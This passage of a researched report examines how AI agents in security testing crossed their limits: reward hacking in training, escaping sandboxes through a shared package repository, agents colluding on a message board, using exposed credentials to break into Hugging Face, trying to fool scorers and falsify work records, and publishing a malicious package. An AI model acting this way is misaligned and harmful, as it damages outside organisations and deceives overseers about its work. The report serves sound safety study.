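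Human testers can also object to their instructions before they begin. Coalfire's staff discussed the rules of engagement with the client, and a cautious company could have refused to start until the county had signed. An agent normally starts work when it receives its prompt. It can ask for clarification if the harness allows it, but it doesn't help draft the agreement. The testing company and the developer have to settle the scope, and in Anthropic's case they had misunderstood each other about something as basic as internet access.

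Liability is the clearest difference between human testers and agents. DeMercurio and Wynn say they faced up to seven years in prison, and NIST notes that a client may make an outside company responsible for any damage. No court can jail an agent or make it pay, so any legal consequences fall on the people and companies behind it. They also write the prompt and configure the network, so they have good reason to get both right, but their liability doesn't restrain the agent once the run has begun. A human tester who comes across an unlisted server has a career and a clean record to lose, whereas an agent's caution has to come from its instructions or its training.

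## Third view: the agent must be trained to stop at limits

A good human tester who finds an unlocked payroll machine that nobody mentioned will leave it alone and ask, partly from fear of prison and partly because testers learn on the job where to stop. People who hold the third view want developers to train the same habit into agents, because it would still apply when a sandbox has an opening or the instructions have a gap. No barrier protects the payroll machine in the bakery exercise, so if the tester forgets to mention it, only the agent's training can keep the agent out.

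Anthropic moved towards this view in August 2026, when it added recklessness to its explanation of its own incidents. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which reviewed its training runs after the break-in at Hugging Face and found that they had rewarded agents for continuing past limits.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer often checks only the result, not how the agent got there. NIST warns that models may settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward unless developers design training tasks carefully. The problem was known well before 2026. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that tried to raise their scores by changing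 the tests or the scoring code, often successfully.

OpenAI reviewed millions of runs from training and testing, including the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to break into the package repository, one of the few tools it had, to reach the internet.

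Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. The next day, an agent in the same experiment, this time with some web access, looked for the file on Hugging Face using an access token that somebody had exposed in public. None of these tasks called for hacking. The agent filling in a spreadsheet should have stopped and asked when its connection was blocked.

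Other agents succeeded, and the scorer rewarded them. One had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular date and hour. The site had no way to set that time. The agent explored its surroundings, found a program with more privileges than it needed, and used the program to take control of the machine and change the time. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own, but it instead found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the library exactly.

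OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the charted part of one training run. Cheating in general also rose over the runs behind the July incident, though most of it was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run, the rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, in which agents shared data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. The internal model behind most of the July activity had been in training while agents were using the repository to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

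These findings rest on OpenAI's own account, since METR's independent investigation did not cover the training incidents. A rising rate also doesn't prove that the rewards caused the rise, because a model that becomes more capable during training will also get better at finding ways round obstacles. But the agents in both examples were rewarded for what they did, and reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the rewards probably contributed to the rise.

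### How rewarding persistence leads to probing

OpenAI trained the internal model to be highly persistent because complex tasks take a long time. This training could encourage break-ins even if nobody wanted them.

Suppose the bakery's order server fails to start in 20 of 1,000 training runs. In the other 980, an agent can pass by attacking the server as intended. In the 20 broken runs, an agent scores zero whether it reports the fault or keeps trying the dead server. But it passes if it gets into the computer that hosts the exercise and reads the flag there, much as o1-preview did in 2024. Reinforcement learning commonly works by comparing attempts at the same task and strengthening whatever the better ones did. If all 20 agents fail, there is no better attempt to strengthen, but if one gets in through the host, training strengthens attacking the host.

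Persistence makes this more likely. An agent usually tries its most promising ideas first, and those left after several hours may be far from what the tester intended. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. An agent's chance of joining in the July misconduct could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it did.

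The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI tries to remove broken tasks from training, but its training runs are so large, and small faults in the set-up so common, that it has trouble making sure every task can be solved as intended. What agents learn from the remaining broken tasks may also affect their behaviour elsewhere. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

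### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan starts with pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The company is adding material about unauthorised access, destructive actions and harm to third parties, and is improving its filtering of machine-written text that could teach bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, it is using reward models more widely to grade agents' conduct. It wants agents to be more honest about what they did and where they failed, and to exploit weaknesses in graders and tools less often. It is also training them to resist messages from unverified sources, which would include notes left by other agents.

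OpenAI has also promised to set thresholds for intervening. Depending on how serious the misbehaviour is, the company will contain it immediately, correct it during the training run or correct it before the next run. It will test alignment throughout a model's development, even if the model is only for internal use. This change is important because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

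Grading conduct could change what an agent learns from the bakery's 20 broken runs. If the agent loses more by breaking into the host than it gains from the flag, training will discourage the break-in. A reward for correctly reporting that the server is down would go further, because the agent would gain something by stopping. OpenAI's training in honesty about failure comes close to this, but the plan doesn't explicitly include such a reward. The size of the reward would need care, since an agent rewarded too heavily for giving up might learn to call every hard task impossible.

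### Is the training helping?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. One checks whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a weakness planted as a temptation, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. This is a sensible test to add because the July agents went wrong on problems of this kind.

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on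 what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it would push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The decision shows that a developer can measure this habit and act on the result. The results of the training are less encouraging. Two months after the break-in, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was worse at staying within its authority than the one before, though much of its training may have predated the new measures. Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so training for independence may also make agents less inclined to ask permission. One model isn't enough to establish that, and Astra's successor seems to have done much better.

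That successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on "ordinary tasks". It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
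| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% | Faisal |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Gray Swan says an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The test therefore covers harm to outsiders as well as dishonest scores, so it is more relevant to the third view than its name, "Reward Hacking", suggests.

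The results are consistent with training that works. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the tracker does not show why the models behaved differently, and they may differ in size and other respects. The margins of error are also large. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models may not mean much. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for the margins of error to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

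### What the tracker leaves open about security work

An offensive agent has to get past some access controls and stop at others, so a model could do well on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks without having learned to tell the two kinds of control apart. The public tracker also covers released models, but an unreleased model did most of the damage in July.

The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the usual reason for taking ordinary tasks seriously. It is reasonable to treat a high cheating score on these tasks as a warning about what a model might do in security work, but a low score gives only limited reassurance.

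Results from actual security tasks are worse. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks for the security company Dreadnode. With no instruction against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. These figures and Gray Swan's can't serve as a before and after, because Kouremetis published in July, before the newest models in Gray Swan's tracker came out, and the 37.1% is a share of passes rather than of all runs.

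Cheating is also difficult to count. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with a NIST review that found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark. NIST warned that its tool for reviewing transcripts could miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of the problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The same approach would suit security exercises, where a tester could leave the bakery's payroll machine unlocked and record every agent that accessed it.

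### When users want the shortcut

The habit may be hard to train away because users often want shortcuts. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug will be pleased if it finds the fix in the project's version history, but in a test the same search may be cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the boundary hard to draw during training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the program that grades the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that Thaman found an explicit rationale in the models' reasoning in 72% of the cheating episodes. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI itself points to many cases in 2026 that look deliberate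 and premeditated.

This is a serious difficulty for training agents to use good judgement about shortcuts in general, but it is less serious for the limits that matter most in security work. A trainer can penalise an agent for entering a machine outside its scope without deciding which shortcuts are acceptable elsewhere. In the bakery exercise, the trainer could put a copy of the flag on the payroll machine, make it easier to get, and fail any agent that took it instead of the one on the order server. The agent could still learn to break into computers, but it would also have to learn which ones it had permission to attack.

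Penalties work only when the offence is detected, so an agent may learn to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up. Agents already hide misconduct in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe attempts to evade monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. OpenAI's plan to reward honesty as well as good conduct is therefore sensible, but GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at both honesty and conduct.

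### Can anyone prove that a habit will hold?

People who prefer barriers object that nobody can prove a trained disposition, because even a long series of good results leaves some doubt. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 3,000 times with the unlocked payroll machine within reach, and it never goes in. When something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in a thousand. If the laboratory then launches 20,000 runs, as many as 20 agents might be expected to enter the payroll machine. Reducing that number to one would take about 60,000 clean tests.

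Those tests would also have to resemble the real runs. MIRI reports that models' reasoning sometimes includes explicit "metagaming", which means thinking about the test rather than simply doing the task. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real run.

An agent may also behave differently around other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of others' work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A laboratory that tests its agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate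 what they will do if they find a way to communicate.

Supporters of training can reply that nobody has proved a sandbox secure either, and that a habit of stopping at limits can be useful even if it sometimes fails. In the earlier example of a shared package repository, the laboratory could expect about 20 escapes. If training stops 19 out of 20 agents from trying, the laboratory should expect one. This assumes that the agents that still try are no better at escaping than the others, which may be optimistic because they are likely to be the ones with impossible tasks and the most time to spend on them.

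## Do agents cross limits they recognise? The Hugging Face attack

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and some went ahead after writing that the attack was outside their task. The case is the best public evidence on whether an agent will respect a limit it recognises, because outside investigators have read the agents' reasoning. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research read it at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

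### From an impossible task to a message board

OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym runs on 7 July, launching tens of thousands of agents. Each was meant to work alone, and some had budgets large enough to keep them working for days. According to METR, each agent was instructed to attack its target only through the assigned flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

One agent spent hours on a task it could not solve. Its target program throws away the output of the faulty step, so an attacker cannot exploit the flaw. By the time the agent had worked this out, it had also noticed that agents in other sandboxes were using the same package repository. Late on 8 July it left a short message there asking for ideas.

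Other agents soon found the message because they were also searching the repository for a way round their tasks. "We've found other agents!" one wrote. Some had already started a smaller board elsewhere in the repository, but the new one quickly overtook it. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

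Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym. The cheat gave them the flag for any task, which METR believes would have been enough to pass.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its AI judge to reject any flag obtained without exploiting the assigned flaw. OpenAI had never switched the judge on, but the agents didn't know this. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to deceive the judge.

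### Agents working for one another

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The board's founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. METR estimates that, while the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that started with this organiser. Large groups of agents looked for general ways to make the scorer accept a false pass, and agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work.

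Some of their experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them, so organisers recruited agents that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One volunteer's run ended right after its test, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but then wrote "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", reasoning that the result would be valuable to many others.

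An agent that sought only its own passing score would have had no reason to volunteer, so the reward for passing, which is central to the third view, can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to unofficial channels. METR didn't notice any agent that simply took other agents' discoveries while steering those agents towards its own task.

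Agents may need little encouragement to start working together. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated parts of the incident and found that agents began coordinating when one line in a configuration file listed a shared board. No rule in that experiment forbade messages. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so the experiment did not reproduce the trade in credentials that made the July board so dangerous.

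### From the repository to Hugging Face

Other OpenAI agents had already reached the public internet through the repository in May, and agents in the July runs did so on 8 July. The next morning, the July agents took control of a test environment that had nothing to do with their own tests. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using it to run a similar benchmark called CyberGym. The agents used the environment for web research and later as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was not affected.

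The board's founder had meanwhile noticed a dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym. Users needed the owner's approval to open it, so the founder asked whether any other agent had Hugging Face credentials. On 10 July an agent found some that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials in a public dataset, whereas METR mentions two that worked. Some agents also requested access to private datasets in the normal way, and a few received it.

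Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. Hugging Face processes datasets that outsiders upload, so its security depends on preventing a dataset from controlling the machine that opens it. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a production worker, one of the units that process these datasets. In less than 13 hours, agents went from access to a single worker to administrative access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together.

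OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed the change to its maintainers, but the change never reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were when it published the disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection only four days later.

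The attack began to fade early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

The agents crossed several limits on the way, some of which had no technical barrier behind them.

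| July 2026 | Limit crossed | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Work alone | Separate sandboxes, but every agent could write to the shared repository |
| 8 July | Stay off the internet | Network rules that the repository could get around |
| 9 July | Stay inside the container | The container's own defences |
| 9 July | Leave the Modal customer's system alone | No login, although agents still had to exploit the application |
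| 10 July | Don't use other people's credentials | Nothing, because the owners had exposed them |
| 11 July | Stay out of Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's security controls |
| 11–12 July | Stay out of its other clusters and private data | Its internal access controls |

Once an agent had internet access and had found a credential in public, only its training or instructions could have stopped it from using that credential. Elsewhere the agents had to defeat working controls, but defeating controls was also their assigned task, so meeting one wasn't a sign that they had gone too far. They had to work that out from what they knew about the task.

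### How much the impossible tasks explain

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. This is higher than 22%, possibly because OpenAI's models produced correct flags for some impossible tasks by another route, as GPT-5.5 often did in the original study. Some of the 198 may also be possible but extremely hard.

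METR describes how an impossible task could lead an agent to the board. When the intended attack fails, the agent looks for a different version of the target software or for instructions online. Both searches lead to the repository, where it may find other agents. But agents that solved their tasks could submit an answer and finish, so those with unsolved tasks probably ran for longer. That would have given them more time to find the board even if failure did not prompt their search. OpenAI's finding that participation could rise with both difficulty and reasoning fits either explanation.

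If agents misbehave mainly because a task is impossible, OpenAI should concentrate on removing broken tasks. If the extra time matters more, shorter runs would help even on sound tasks. The published figures don't separate the two effects, so a laboratory would be wise to do both.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these was unusual on its own, though the combination may have been at this scale. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) points out that benchmarks can contain unsolvable tasks and that developers build agents to persist. OpenAI's agents had also been leaving one another messages since May. A company that tests thousands of persistent agents on a benchmark like this one should expect some to get stuck and plan for what they will do next.

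### What the agents wrote about their limits

METR checked whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and agents often wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems exceeded the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

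About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack. That figure understates how readily they joined, because some had left before the attack started and others arrived as it was ending. METR also found that among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, about 20% were involved at first. Participation rose to more than 90% once an agent had confirmed that Hugging Face's servers would disclose private data.

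These 533 agents were not typical. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so only a small minority joined the board, and most of its long-standing members had already been trying to cheat. The 90% is therefore a poor guide to what an average agent would do if someone offered it a stolen credential. The fact that thousands of agents didn't join is also weak evidence of restraint, because many probably never found the board.

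The internal research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5%. METR understands that the internal model was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with any request, and neither was Sol. In the main set of transcripts from agents that had used the board, 122 of 1,196 (about 10%) came from Sol, which suggests that Sol's agents joined the attack roughly half as often as the internal model's. The estimate is rough, and the difference may be because Sol's agents had less time or arrived at a different point.

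A few agents refused. One judged another agent's datasets malicious and decided it should avoid them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, quotes another agent describing the attack as "clearly unethical" and adding, "We won't". Nobody has published a count of refusals, and the number of agents that never joined can't be used as one, since some may have been busy with other work.

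Other agents were inconsistent about which limits they observed. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it went on using its stolen credentials. Another found an email account on the system it was using and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board first, and a second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed. Yet both were using a system that agents had broken into, and that intrusion was much more serious than a polite email.

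These cases show that an ethical objection could change what an agent did, but METR found that this rarely happened. Agents sometimes seem to have treated the board as an authority, although nobody on it could extend their scope. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention a hesitant agent that went ahead after another agent announced that authorisation had arrived. In the bakery exercise, this would be like one tester letting another into the payroll machine without asking the owner.

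METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a person, and none of those agents tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. The test was flawed because it gave agents no obvious way to report. But METR adds that even the agents that considered reporting didn't look for one, so a reporting tool would help only if agents had also learned to use it.

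*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) tried to reproduce the attack and got a slightly different result. It gave agents an impossible task and a message board that already contained the means of reaching the internet. The agents rarely expressed ethical reservations while they worked, but when asked to reflect afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and done wrong.

An agent may therefore recognise a violation when asked about it later, even if it didn't consider the question during the task. Such an agent needs a reminder at the right moment, whereas one that writes "out of scope" and continues has already recognised the limit. The later admissions are weak evidence of what the agents understood during the task, though, because asking an agent to reflect may itself suggest that something went wrong.

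### Were they looking for answers or studying the scorer?

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents inferred that Hugging Face might host answers to their tasks and attacked it to get them. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar conclusion.

METR thinks most agents were more interested in the scorer than in stolen answers. They already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. They needed to know how the scorer decided whether a flag was legitimate, which they might have learned from records of other agents' attempts.

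To test this explanation, METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive that the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
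| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agents had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. It also warns that the top two motives are hard to tell apart, because an agent might want someone else's attempt either for the answer or for clues about the grading.

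METR's explanation is more convincing for the group as a whole, because it accounts for why the agents kept working for days after they had the flags. A separate OpenAI statement, quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid, is close to METR's view and describes the agents' mistaken belief about the grader as "a failed metagame". The search for answers probably still mattered to many individual agents, and some had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was trying to find old records containing new ideas and to "help broader ecosystem".

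If the agents had mainly been looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the incentive to attack by making sure that no solutions were available online. If they had mainly been trying to understand the scorer, it could have told them truthfully how the scoring worked. Neither measure would have addressed the 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. An agent that collects access for possible later use will find reasons to break into other systems too.

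In all of these explanations, the agents were trying to pass a test or help others pass it. METR reports no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. That makes the attack less sinister, but it is just as worrying, because the agents attacked a company they knew was not part of their task in order to reach an ordinary goal.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not have read them all in that time. They gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

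These agents made mistakes. One invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Another summarised a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR can't rule out that they lied, and worries that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. That bias would probably make the attacking agents look more scrupulous than they were, so it gives little reason to doubt that they knowingly crossed limits, and more reason to doubt the accounts of their ethical hesitation.

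A more serious weakness is that the finding about scope rests on only 10 to 30 transcripts. METR drew them mainly from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the rule of thumb for clean test runs, if none of 30 random transcripts contains an agent that thought the attack was allowed, the true share could still be about 10%. With only ten transcripts, it could be about a quarter. METR's evidence therefore supports the claim that agents often recognised the limit, but it can't establish that nearly all did.

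The participation figures are more reliable because OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that it had transcripts covering a little over 90% of these agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the findings, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the text notes every removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered the need to keep companies willing to invite investigators in when making some editorial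 decisions. These disclosures make the findings easier to trust, but outsiders still can't check them against the transcripts.

Lemieux and Abouzeid treat an agent's written reasoning as the agent's own account, not a perfect record of why it acts. They are highly confident that the agents carried out the attack, but have only medium confidence in its cause. Their caution matters most for motive, because an agent may write down one reason and act on another. Still, when an agent writes that the user authorised only the target server, it at least shows that it had the information it needed to stop.

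### What the attack means for the three views

The attack strongly supports the first view's practical advice. Every step outside OpenAI depended on getting past its network controls, which agents did through the repository. A sandbox with no such path would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents had decided about their scope. Their decisions still affected how hard the sandbox was to defend, because a barrier needs to be stronger when hundreds of cooperating agents are trying to break it than when they will leave it alone.

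The second view has less support. Agents discussed the restriction on their method at length and put enormous effort into getting round it, so they had not misunderstood it. Some also correctly inferred that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway. A defender of this view can fairly criticise the prompt, because the instructions, as METR describes them, specified what would earn a pass but didn't expressly forbid agents to touch other people's systems. An explicit prohibition might have deterred the agents more than their own inference did, but METR could not test this on the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

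For the third view, the attack confirms that a model can recognise a limit without reliably stopping at it. It also shows how demanding the standard for training would have to be. If 99% of the 533 long-standing members of the board had refused to take part, about five would still have attacked. When agents share their discoveries, the least scrupulous members determine what the whole group can do. In this attack, a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract private data, and it shared them with everyone else.

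The attack can't show whether the same agents would have behaved better alone. METR believes that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of what the group achieved. Working together may have enabled the agents to do what each was already willing to do, or it may have made them more willing. One agent cited its peers as a reason to continue, which suggests that being in a group made a difference, but a controlled comparison would require running the same model on the same impossible tasks without a message board.

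## How far do instructions and false beliefs explain what agents do?

METR found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that thought the company was part of its task. In Anthropic's incidents, the agents usually believed, or at least wrote, that the organisations they broke into were part of their task, and Anthropic had misinformed them about where they were. Their runs are therefore a better test of how much harm a truthful briefing could have prevented.

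### Six runs and three victims

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents the next day. In six of 141,006 runs, agents had broken into real organisations' systems. These agents had all been falsely told that there was no internet access, and had been given no limits on where to look for the flag. Two of the three organisations learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

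Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs and did the most serious damage. Its task was to find the name of a particular user of an invented company's chat application. After failing for a long time against the intended target, it looked for anything else the company owned and found a real company with nearly the same name. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live customer data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account and collected users' chat histories. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

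The invented company's documents mentioned a Python package that didn't exist, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public service from which most people install Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages for malware. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database. Mythos 5 thought that it was in a simulation, and one reason it gave was that the computers around it correctly showed the year as 2026.

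An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 possible replacements and broke into one company's systems, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It had concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

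In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped. It tentatively suggested that more advanced models might respond better to signs that a target was real. Its later experiments are hard to reconcile with this idea.

Anthropic ran those experiments by taking transcripts of the incidents up to a chosen moment, changing something in them and letting the model continue, many times over. Another model simulates the network's replies, so the replays don't touch any real systems. When Anthropic replayed the internal model from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of doing so. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't,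 the model might have carried on indefinitely.

### What Mythos 5 could have known

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each output that the original had received from its tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

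This gap probably overstates the model's bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, but nobody had asked the original. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that falsely said there was no internet connection, and an agent that trusts its operator should discount the first few signs of a real network.

An agent shouldn't keep discounting signs that it is on the real internet, though. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign it sees is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent signs, the agent should think there is about a 72% chance that it is on the real internet. The signs in this case were not fully independent, since a good simulation would imitate many features of the internet at once. But the model took almost 1,900 actions in the transcript and never systematically tested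 whether it was in a simulation.

The replays test more directly whether the belief controlled the behaviour. Just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Anthropic added stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, about as often as without the added signs. In one of those replays, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

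A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet had a much stronger effect. After reading it, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. While a careful human tester wants proof that a target is in scope before attacking it, Mythos 5 behaved as though it needed proof that a target was real before it would leave it alone.

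Its answers to questions also changed suspiciously. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, and to nearly zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence had only grown stronger. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a chance of real harm, it withdrew its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

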